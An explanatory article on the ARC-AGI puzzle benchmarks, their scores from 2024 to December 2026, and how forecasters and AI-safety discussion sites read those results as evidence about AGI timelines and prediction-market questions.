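# How AI timeline forecasters and the AI safety community read ARC-AGI results

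## The ARC-AGI tests and the scores reached by December 2026

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests and a yearly competition also called ARC Prize. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of static grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions.

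The scores interest people who try to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI usually means an AI that can do or learn almost anything a person can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines it more strictly, as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, and do so as efficiently as a human.

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. Someone might put 10% on AGI by 2028 and 50% by 2040, then change those numbers after a surprising test result. Forecasters call this an update. Much of the argument over ARC-AGI and timelines takes place on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about risks from AI.

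Two other sites collect the forecasts. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities or dates in answer to questions, and the site combines the answers into a community prediction. Manifold is a prediction market that runs mainly on play money. Users buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as a probability. Each question on both sites has resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it. Whether a forecast turns out right can therefore depend on details such as which ARC-AGI puzzles a score comes from and how much a system may spend.

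### One puzzle from start to finish

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each made up of an input and an output. The same unstated rule turns every input into its output. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce the matching output.

In a simple puzzle, the first input might be a black grid with a green square outline near the top and a green zigzag near the bottom. The output is identical except that the inside of the square is yellow. The rule could be to fill in squares, the largest shape, or whatever is near the top. The second pair has two irregular green outlines, a big one at the top and a small one in a bottom corner. Both are filled with yellow in the output, which rules out all three guesses. In the third pair, one outline has a one-cell gap, and its inside stays black. So the rule is probably that black cells fully enclosed by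 green cells turn yellow.

The test grid is larger and has seven or eight outlines, a few of them with gaps. The solver has to choose the size of the output grid and the colour of every cell. One wrong cell fails the attempt, and ARC Prize allows two attempts. Language models usually get the puzzle as rows of digits, each standing for a colour, rather than as the coloured grid a person sees.

Each puzzle has a different rule, which is supposed to defeat memorisation. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, an account of training a very small model on the test, Vakde counts only about a thousand puzzles, with some concepts in common.

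In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves the matching program, and the model applies it. With enough of the right training data, he argues, such a model can reach any level of skill at a particular task and still fail at a new one. It has no stored program for a puzzle with an unfamiliar rule, so it has to combine pieces of what it knows into a new program while working on the puzzle. Chollet took the near-zero scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 as evidence that those models could not do this.

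The design has weaknesses. Chollet himself has said that brute-force search through possible programs could score up to 50% on ARC-AGI-1 years before language models made much progress. Models can also learn the general style of the puzzles from published examples. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the prompt used digits and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour scheme. ARC Prize (2025) concluded that the model had been exposed to a good deal of ARC data, and believed that this was helping models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it could not tell how much or whether the developers intended it.

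### Secret puzzles, spending limits and the Grand Prize

ARC Prize keeps many of the puzzles secret. Anyone can download the public set and train on it. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, and its puzzles could leak because they pass through the servers of companies such as OpenAI and Google during a test. The private set is used only in the competition. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* says that an ARC-AGI-2 competition entry must attempt 240 hidden puzzles across the semi-private and private sets.

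The same model can score differently on different sets of puzzles. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model, which scored 82.8% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 75.7% on the 100 semi-private ones with the same settings. OpenAI had trained that model on 75% of the public training puzzles, which are separate from both evaluation sets, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

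Spending limits matter as much as secrecy. The competition runs on Kaggle, a site for data science contests, where entrants submit code that must run offline on fixed hardware. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts the compute budget at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The leaderboard itself, by contrast, is open to commercial models and lists any system that costs less than $10,000 to run.

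The competition's largest award, the Grand Prize, required a system to score 85% on the private set within the Kaggle limits, and its makers to publish the code. The o3 preview's best score, 87.5%, did not meet these requirements. It was achieved on the semi-private set by a closed model, at a cost that ARC Prize later estimated at $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize says it paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

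ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* kept 85% as the objective for 2026 but slightly changed the Grand Prize rule. Because this was the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest, the prize would go to the highest-scoring entry.

### What people score

People often quote 85% as the human level on ARC-AGI. That figure comes from the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, which are easier than the ones used for official scores, so it is a poor comparison for a result like o3's. A later New York University study of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, found an average of about 77%. Strong solvers do much better. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's competition, describes two testers who scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

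The average tester scored about 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The test also has a human baseline of 100%, because at least two people solved each puzzle. If ten people each solve a different 60% of the puzzles, together they may well solve all of them, though no individual comes close. ARC Prize fairly uses the group result to show that people can solve every puzzle without training, but it doesn't mean that an ordinary person would score 100%. An AI system that scored 70% would already be ahead of the average tester.

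### The scores, 2024 to 2026

ARC Prize itself measured most of the scores below. The exceptions are the 2026 competition result and the latest ARC-AGI-3 score, which come from press coverage of the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | direct answers |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | semi-private set, within the $10,000 limit |
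| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 87.5% | semi-private set, 172 times the compute |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | commercial model |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3, released version | about 3% | commercial model |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.03% | private set, Kaggle limits |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | commercial model |
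| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | 91.25% | private set, Kaggle limits |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | best model at launch | 0.51% | semi-private set |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | semi-private set |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | semi-private set, standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | standard harness |

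The GPT-4o figure understates what people could achieve with that model. In June 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached about 50% on public puzzles by having GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each one. Not all the progress on ARC-AGI-1 came from large commercial models. When o3 set its record in December 2024, a combination of cheap Kaggle entries could already score 81% on the private set. By late 2026 the test was no longer useful for comparing the best models. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten entries between June and November 2026 have the same ARC-AGI-1 score, 98.5%.

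ARC-AGI-2 kept the old format but made the puzzles harder. Before its launch, Chollet guessed that o3 might score below 30% on it, even with a lot of compute. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 3%. This was not the version ARC Prize had tested in December 2024.

The 2025 competition winners did better by using test-time training, in which a model keeps learning from a puzzle's own examples before it answers. The winning team, NVARC, reached 24.03% at 20 cents per puzzle, well short of the Grand Prize. Commercial systems scored higher but cost more to run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq built a loop around Gemini 3 Pro that checked and revised candidate answers, which raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost from 81 cents to about $31 per puzzle. Poetiq did not change the model itself, so a gain this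 large can come entirely from the software around a model and the money spent running it.

Commercial models had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2%. Open-source entries passed it in that year's competition, where *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, led them with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's award as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Under the 2026 rules the top entry would have won the prize whatever its score, but Chen's also met the old target of 85%. His score is probably the most demanding result in the table, since the system had to solve unseen puzzles offline and on a small budget. Some of the improvement may reflect a larger field, since 8,466 teams took part across the two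 2026 contests, compared with 1,455 in 2025.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzle format with games. An agent sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of allowed moves. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment to learn what each move does and infer what counts as winning. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the number of actions the agent took with the number that people needed on their first try. A system gets 100% if it finishes every level of every game using no more actions than that human baseline. An agent that scores 60% may therefore have finished more than 60% of the levels, but used more actions than the baseline on some of them.

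When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. At the start of May, GPT-5.5 was at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 then reached 7.8% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September. This rise took less than six months, whereas ARC-AGI-1 went unbeaten for five years before o3.

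The September and December figures in the table are for ARC Prize's standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its moves, and the standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. Scores are higher, up to 100% for GPT-6.2, with a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

ARC-AGI-3 still separates models that score similarly on the older puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3 they score 72.44% and 2.55%. The harness could explain part of that gap, since ARC Prize's list mixes results from both kinds of harness, but the gap seems too large for it to explain everything. In the separate Kaggle contest for ARC-AGI-3, the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and no one claimed that contest's $700,000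 Grand Prize.

ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4 and aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

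## What Greenblatt's and o3's results were taken to show about AGI timelines

In early 2024, language models' low ARC-AGI scores were a prominent argument against expecting AGI soon. Chollet pointed out that children can solve the puzzles, while models with far more knowledge than any person could not. Then came Greenblatt's result with GPT-4o and, six months later, o3's record scores. Some readers concluded that AGI was closer than they had thought. Their reasoning has three premises:

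1. ARC-AGI tests whether a system can handle new problems, an ability that language models supposedly lacked.
2. The new score shows that they have it.
3. The lack of this ability was a main obstacle to AGI.

Someone can accept the scores and still reject the conclusion by denying any one of these.

### How Greenblatt got 50% from GPT-4o

Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) has the model write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and keeps the ones that work. Greenblatt gave GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and as text. The text listed which cells formed connected shapes and, if the grids were the same size, which cells changed between input and output. The prompt also contained examples of step-by-step reasoning he had written by hand. GPT-4o then reasoned about the rule and wrote a program to carry it out, about 5,000 times per puzzle.

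Next came a revision step. Greenblatt took the 12 programs whose outputs were closest to the correct grids, showed GPT-4o what each had actually produced, and asked it to fix them. This gave him about 3,000 more programs. He then ran the programs that got every example pair right on the test input, and submitted the three most common answers. (With two answers, the number ARC Prize now allows, the score drops to 48%.)

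This method checks each program against the example pairs that come with the puzzle. Most wrong programs fail on at least one pair, so GPT-4o can fail thousands of times on a puzzle as long as it succeeds occasionally.

Greenblatt tested the method on 100 puzzles from the public evaluation set, so his 50% score has a standard error of about 5 points. Each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 points. Revision helped more than he expected, raising the score from 37% to 50%. He estimated that without revision, his best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%. Even with revision, reaching 70% would have taken about 2 million programs per puzzle.

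The same model scored 5% when it had to answer directly. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean prompting, sampling and tooling that get more performance out of an existing model. The size of this gap is a reason not to treat a low ARC score as proof that a model lacks an ability. Greenblatt found that GPT-4o could not reliably read the colours in images of grids larger than 12 by 12 and often made off-by-one errors in its code, so some of its failures had little to do with the novelty of the puzzles.

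### Was GPT-4o learning?

Greenblatt took his result as evidence against Chollet's view that language models cannot build new programs for unfamiliar puzzles. He argued that it forces people to give up one of these claims:

- Scoring around 50% on the test puzzles requires at least a little learning on each puzzle.
- Picking the best of a few thousand programs does not count as learning.
- Current language models never learn while working on a problem.

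If some learning is necessary and the selection step does not supply it, then GPT-4o must have learned as it processed the examples. Greenblatt therefore rejects the claim that language models never learn while working. He points out that 6,000 random Python programs would be useless, so GPT-4o must have used the examples to get close to the right rule. He also says this learning was much weaker than a person's, since otherwise he would not have needed thousands of tries.

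One possible reply is that the puzzles don't require learning. Chollet's estimate that brute-force search could reach 50% on ARC-AGI-1 gives this some support. But a system that reaches that score with a few thousand guesses is probably not searching blindly, and Greenblatt had not trained the model on many similar puzzles. GPT-4o may also have memorised answers, since a commenter noted that its training data included the public puzzle files. Greenblatt thought memorisation was very unlikely to explain much of the result. His method later scored 43% on the unpublished semi-private puzzles, which suggests he was mostly right.

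Other commenters objected that GPT-4o had not done the work alone. One argued, with Chollet's agreement, that a language model combined with a code interpreter is "neurosymbolic", meaning that it joins a neural network to exact, rule-following software. Chollet had been recommending this kind of combination because there are far too many possible programs to search blindly, and a neural network can direct the search towards promising ones. On this reading, Greenblatt's result supports Chollet's approach and doesn't show that bigger language models are enough. Someone replied that human programmers also do much worse without an interpreter, so calling the system neurosymbolic proves little. The first commenter then said that a high score from a model that takes the puzzle as a prompt and returns the solution would refute the neurosymbolic view. o3 came close to doing this six months later.

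A more serious problem is that a human designed much of the search. Greenblatt spent six days on it. He wrote the examples, split the puzzles into two types with separate prompts, and rejected any answer identical to the test input because ARC never uses one. He admitted that splitting the puzzles into many more types would somewhat defeat the point of the test. So GPT-4o could handle new puzzles after a skilled person had prepared it for that style of puzzle, which is a weaker ability than handling new problems in general.

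The claim of "SoTA" (state of the art) in the title was also doubtful. Greenblatt had compared his 50% on public puzzles with a record of 34% on the private set, but the earlier record-holding method had scored 52% on public puzzles. Greenblatt accepted the correction and said he would not have claimed the record had he known. The correction doesn't undermine his argument about learning, but anyone who changed their views because of a sudden jump from 34% to 50% was mistaken.

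### The first reactions to o3

o3 needed much less help. The prompt told it to find the common rule that turns input grids into output grids, and it answered with a grid.

Chollet wrote for ARC Prize that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He attributed o3's scores to its ability to recombine what it knew while working on a puzzle, rather than to scaling, and thought no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same scores. OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, but he guessed that it searched through many possible chains of thought, the written reasoning steps a model produces before answering, while another model judged which were promising. Chollet also wrote that o3 was not AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles.

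On the EA Forum, a reader, tobycrisford, called the ARC result "a huge update" in response to Stein-Perlman's *o3* (2024), a post summarising the announcement. This reader had found Chollet's case against language models convincing, mainly because Chollet backed it with an unbeaten test. Chollet could have dismissed o3's method as against the spirit of the test, but he called it a breakthrough. To tobycrisford, AGI looked closer whether Chollet had been wrong about language models or o3 was a new kind of system.

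The o3 results mostly changed the distant end of tobycrisford's timeline. Before o3, tobycrisford had put a significant probability on AGI being impossible this century. Afterwards, tobycrisford found it much less plausible that AGI was 100 years away, though it still seemed many years off.

In January 2025, Chollet described ARC-AGI-1 as the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without stored knowledge. He said that passing it shows a system has more than zero fluid intelligence, but shows "rather little" about how much it has or how close it is to a human. When another reader quoted this on the EA Forum, tobycrisford answered that going from zero to more than zero is itself a major milestone, and that the open question is how easily the ability scales. Both points seem right to me as readings of the score, but the second makes the score's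 significance depend mostly on scaling, which one test result cannot show.

### Six attempts or 1,024

o3 scored 75.7% in ARC Prize's cheaper run, where it made 6 attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% in the expensive run, where it made 1,024. ARC Prize's token counts work out to about 56,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt in both runs, so the second run cost more because o3 made more attempts, not because each attempt was longer.

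Nobody outside OpenAI knew for certain how o3 turned 1,024 attempts into one answer. A commenter in the LessWrong thread for the same post, *o3*, passed on a rumour that it gave the most common answer. To see how that could help, suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being right and the wrong answers rarely match. Six attempts will all be wrong more than half the time, but in 1,024 attempts the correct answer will appear about 100 times and be the most common.

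The amount of computing o3 used made some readers think less of its result. Yarrow Bouchard, an EA Forum writer who doubts that AGI is near, became less excited about it after learning that the expensive run took about 43 million words per puzzle. The philosopher Toby Ord remarked that his ten-year-old could solve these puzzles in about four minutes. On LessWrong, a sceptical commenter took the price, thousands of dollars per puzzle, as a sign of extreme brute force.

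Others replied that the cheaper run was more informative. With only six attempts, at about $20 per puzzle on the prices quoted at the time, o3 already did far better than its predecessor, o1. This is a good reply, because the other 1,018 attempts added less than 12 points, or about 1.6 points each time the number of attempts doubled. But in six attempts o3 still generated roughly 250,000 words per puzzle, which is nothing like how a person solves one.

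Readers also disagreed about how fast the price would fall. Chollet expected o3's abilities to compete with human labour on cost fairly soon. One LessWrong commenter thought o3 would become orders of magnitude cheaper within months, because OpenAI had announced it before optimising it. Another pointed out that neither GPT-4 nor the game-playing system AlphaZero had become 1,000 times cheaper in five months. By December 2026 the cost objection was much weaker, because the winning competition entry had beaten the harder ARC-AGI-2 within Kaggle's small budget.

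### Brute force, practice and large grids

The LessWrong sceptic mainly worried that o3's ability would not carry over to real-world tasks. Generating huge numbers of candidate solutions works when a problem is well-posed and its solutions are easy to check, but few real-world plans meet those conditions.

One reply was that people also solve hard problems by producing many ideas and discarding most of them. Another commenter noted that IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by checking 200 million moves per second, but the same approach failed at Go, where the possibilities multiply much faster. The commenter argued that ARC-AGI is small and tidy, so it is probably closer to chess, while science and everyday life might be even harder to search than Go. But the commenter conceded that if an AI did beat humans at science through brute force, its lack of insight would be little comfort.

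A commenter argued that o3 should be taken seriously because OpenAI seemed to have a training method that could be scaled far beyond human ability on any task with checkable answers. The commenter found this alarming even if nothing carried over to other tasks. The argument is a stronger reason to expect rapid progress in mathematics and programming than to expect AGI, at least on definitions that require learning almost anything a person can.

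Another complaint was that o3 had trained on questions like those in the test. *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a LessWrong post, objects to comparing o3 with models that had no reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on such questions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My* (2024), a round-up of reactions, instead counts it in o3's favour that the model had seen only about 300 ARC puzzles, whereas earlier record-holders had trained on much larger synthetic sets. An OpenAI researcher he quotes said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the team had not been thinking about ARC.

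Mowshowitz also discusses an analysis by Mike Bober-Irizar, who found that language models, unlike people, do much worse on puzzles with larger grids. When Bober-Irizar enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. o3 may therefore have done well partly because it was the first model that could keep track of a large grid written as text. This undermines the argument for an update. If older models failed because they lost track of the grid, their low scores were poor evidence that they couldn't handle new problems, and o3's high score was poor evidence that this had changed.

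### Why readers moved by different amounts

Even if o3 could handle new problems, AGI would be much closer only if that had been a main obstacle, and many readers saw others. Hawk.Yang, an EA Forum user replying to tobycrisford, listed planning, long projects and permanent memory, and kept a timeline in the 2030s. A LessWrong commenter asked whether o3 could run a profitable business or learn from its mistakes in use. Another thought the missing pieces, mainly self-management and memory of past events, would be fairly easy to add. Mowshowitz cared more about o3's programming results, because an AI that programs well could speed up AI research. o3's mathematics and programming results came out on the same day as its ARC score, so it is hard to tell how much of anyone's update was due to ARC.

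Starting points matter too. As an illustration, take two readers who agree about the evidence. Both think o3's score had a 5% chance of happening if language models faced a basic obstacle to handling new problems, and a 40% chance if they did not. The first reader was 80% confident in the obstacle and the second 10%. Bayes' rule gives their new levels of confidence:

- First reader: (0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 33%
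- Second reader: (0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 1.4%

If both readers give AGI by 2035 a 10% chance with the obstacle and a 50% chance without it, the first reader's overall probability rises from 18% to 37%, and the second reader's from 46% to only 49%. tobycrisford, who had trusted Chollet's argument, resembles the first reader. Hawk.Yang already expected AGI in the 2030s, so that estimate had less room to rise.

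In the same example, the brute-force objection makes o3's score weaker evidence against the obstacle. If the first reader thinks brute force gave o3 a 30% chance of scoring that well despite the obstacle, their confidence that the obstacle exists falls only from 80% to 75%.

### The argument from ARC-AGI-2

Before ARC-AGI-2 was public, Chollet guessed that o3 might score below 30% on it, which gave sceptics a new argument. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post called the guess close to proof that o3's ability did not generalise. The released version of o3 later scored about 3% on the test.

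Bouchard (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, called o3's score clear evidence that the best models had far less general intelligence than people, who averaged 60%. Bouchard argued that failing the test showed a system was not AGI, though passing it would not make a system AGI. He recommended the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as the best available measure of progress toward AGI, and would not have been surprised if the top score was still below 60% on 1 January 2026.

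The 3% score was weak grounds for dismissing the excitement of December 2024, because it came from a different model. At medium effort, the released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, well below the preview's 75.7%. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, the released model also often failed to return an answer at its highest effort setting. The low score did show that the released model was not AGI, but AGI timelines depended on how fast the score would rise, which a single result couldn't show.

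In January 2026, another EA Forum user, Greg Colbourn, pointed out that the top score had reached 54% in eight months. Bouchard's guess about the 60% line had held by six points. Bouchard now gave more weight to the possibility that companies were training on their own ARC-style puzzles, and suggested judging AI by whether it does economically useful work. In the same thread, David Mathers, who has an Oxford doctorate, reported failing to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle within a few minutes. Mathers is a general intelligence, so failing some of the puzzles doesn't prove that a system isn't one. Bouchard tried the same puzzle and missed one of its rules.

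The top score had reached 95.8% by November 2026. This doesn't affect Bouchard's claim that a high score would not amount to AGI, and the worry about training on similar puzzles is reasonable. But the earlier 3% score is no longer evidence that AGI is far away. Anyone who lengthened their timeline because of that score should have shortened it again as the score rose, unless they had also stopped trusting the test.

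## Forecasting questions about ARC, and how far AGI forecasts moved

Before o3, forecasters on several sites tried to predict when AI would reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1. Some questions covered any AI at any cost, some set a spending limit, and some were about the Grand Prize. These differences mattered little while every system scored far below 85%, but once o3 came out, which forecasters were right depended on the terms of their question.

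### How o3 settled three questions

The simplest question was Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%*. It resolved to 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3. The median forecast was 8 July 2026, about a year and a half too late, and forecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen before late June 2025. But only four people had answered, so this is weak evidence of what forecasters in general expected.

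Greenblatt's Manifold market, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, had a spending limit of roughly $10,000, in line with ARC Prize's limit for its public leaderboard. o3's cheaper run scored 82.8% on the 400 public puzzles, and ARC Prize originally put its cost at $6,677. The expensive run scored 91.5% but used about 172 times as much compute, which would cost roughly $1.15 million at the same rate. Neither run passed 85% within the limit, so the market resolved NO for 1 January 2025.

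The price of the cheaper run is still unclear. ARC Prize now lists it at $66,772, far over the limit, but the same table lists 111 million tokens, which would cost $8,880 at the $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize says it used. The market resolves the same way at any of these prices because o3 missed 85%. If o3 had scored three points higher, the result would have depended on which price Greenblatt accepted. He had warned in the criteria that it was unclear how to treat private models with no known price.

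Manifold's market *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* required a score of 85% on the private set. About 200 people traded on it, and the price was 49% on 16 December 2024, four days before OpenAI announced o3. That price was reasonable at the time. One buyer pointed to a new paper on test-time training that reported 61.9% on public puzzles.

Because o3 was a closed and expensive model, it did not qualify for the prize. By October 2025 the market's price had fallen to about 12%, and nobody claimed the prize by the deadline. Although AI improved a lot that year, the price probably fell because ARC Prize moved its 2025 competition to the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The market's criteria kept the bar at 85% even if ARC Prize changed its requirements, and its title later specified the 2024 dataset, so a winner would have had to beat a test that was no longer part of the competition.

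In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt argued that ARC Prize should allow more compute because expensive results give advance warning. He wrote that a method that costs ten times as much as human labour today will probably cost far less in a few years. His prediction held for ARC, where the winning entry of 2026 was cheap.

### Greenblatt's own predictions

Greenblatt also published five probabilities in June 2024, only one of which is easy to score. He gave an 80% chance that next-generation models, such as GPT-5, would be able to substantially advance performance on ARC-AGI. That came true, since GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026.

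Two others were about a hypothetical project in which three top engineers spend a year and $10 million of compute fine-tuning GPT-4o. He gave their system a 70% chance of beating a typical Mechanical Turk worker on the test puzzles for less than $100 per puzzle, and a 35% chance of reaching 85%. He guessed that typical workers would score about 70%.

o3 is the closest match to this project. A commenter on LessWrong was fairly sure that OpenAI had built it on GPT-4o, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. If so, the cheaper run roughly fit the 70% prediction, scoring 82.8% at about $17 per puzzle at the original price. It also fell just short of 85%. But OpenAI probably used more than three engineers and $10 million, so o3 can't settle either prediction.

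The last two predictions were about running Greenblatt's exact method on a new model with much better vision. He gave it a 60% chance of beating typical workers and a 30% chance of reaching 85%. Newer models could soon solve most of the puzzles without writing thousands of programs, so there was little reason to try this. That leaves only one of the five predictions to check, which is too few to tell whether he was well calibrated.

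### Guessing the winning score in 2024 and 2025

Forecasters also tried to predict the winning score in each year's competition. On the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, 45 people answered the question *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2024). Their final combined forecast gave a 94% chance that the winning score would be between 55% and 70%, and a 2% chance that it would be between 40% and 55%, where it actually fell.

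The Brier score is one measure of this miss. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. The crowd's forecast scores 1.85. Giving each of the five ranges 20% would have scored 0.80.

This scoring is harsh on a near miss. Open-source systems levelled off at about 53% on ARC-AGI-1, according to Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?*, so the winner was probably only about two points below the crowd's favourite range. The crowd's mistake was to be 94% sure of that range when its edge was so close to the result.

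A year later, the 17 forecasters in Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) did much better. They gave a 54% probability to the correct range of 20% to 30%, and their Brier score works out to 0.31. A similar question, Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), was about the top score on the public leaderboard on 31 August. The median forecast among its 124 forecasters was 23.95%. The competition's winner scored 24.03%, but on the private set and later in the year.

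Manifold traders were too optimistic. At one point in 2025, prices in Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* market implied an expected winning score of 41.5% and only a 23% chance of the correct range. They also implied about a 26% chance that the winner would reach 50%, while a separate Manifold market on that event was at 16%. The two should have matched because they depended on the same score. Only 29 people had traded in the first market, and the ten-point gap suggests that its prices were not very reliable.

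Some traders also misunderstood what they were betting on. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* covered only the winner of the Top Score Prize, which had to be open-source and run on about $50 of compute. Even so, one trader had followed a related market as it rose above 50% in anticipation of GPT-5, then lost money when GPT-5 disappointed. Another trader asked what commercial language models had to do with it. The market resolved NO on 5 December 2025. Poetiq's system, built on a commercial model, reached 54% that year, so a trader could have been right about AI progress and still lost the bet.

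### The Grand Prize in 2026

The market on a Grand Prize before January 2027 stood at about 32% in October 2025 and 45% in June 2026. With eight months to go, one trader estimated 12%. The trader wrote that the best open-source score within the spending limit was 24%, 61 points below the Grand Prize threshold, and took the launch of ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that ARC Prize expected nobody to win on ARC-AGI-2.

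Chen and three other teams passed 85% in December 2026. The trader had used the size of the gap to judge how long it would take to close. But by the trader's own account, commercial models were already scoring around 77% in the spring, a sign that the puzzles were within reach of existing methods.

The trader also seems to have overlooked the new rule that the top score would win the 2026 Grand Prize. ARC Prize guaranteed a $500,000 pool for the leading entries. Under the market's criteria, if the accuracy threshold changed, a binding commitment to pay the prize would be enough for YES. On this reading, the price should have been far above 45% in June, whatever people thought about AI. The other reading required 85% accuracy, and Chen's score meets that too.

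Forecasts of the highest score by any AI on ARC-AGI-2 were more accurate. In early 2026, the combined estimate of 724 forecasters on Metaculus was that the highest score before 2027 would be 91.4%, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps copies of Metaculus pages. By November the highest score was 95.8%.

### Bets on ARC-AGI-3

Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* is a good example of forecasters not underestimating AI. At the start of May 2026, the best models had scored below 1%. In June, traders gave a 15% chance that a model would reach 50% before July and a 52% chance that one would before January 2027. GPT-6 Astra passed 50% in early September, so traders were right to give the later date a substantial chance.

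ARC Prize changed its scoring while this market was open. It began comparing an AI's moves on each level with those of the median human player instead of the second-best, and raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%. The market's creator was annoyed because people had already traded under the old rules, but used the new ones because nobody outside ARC Prize could calculate scores the old way. The change added only about half a point to scores, far too little to affect the outcome.

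Traders argued at greater length about the human baseline in Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*. Under the old rules, one trader finished eight levels of a game in 469 moves, compared with 577 for the baseline, but scored only 76.6%. The trader had used more moves than the baseline on a couple of levels and got no extra credit for using fewer on the others. Traders complained that a person could beat the baseline overall and still score below "human".

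That market traded at 16% around May 2026, and one trader put the chance below 1%. In September, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra, running with the provider adapter, had used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. GPT-6.2 scored 100% with an adapter in November, but the best score on the standard harness was still 81.2% in December. I would resolve the market YES because its criteria leave the judgement to ARC Prize and do not mention a harness. However, someone who had bet on a comparison under standard conditions could fairly complain.

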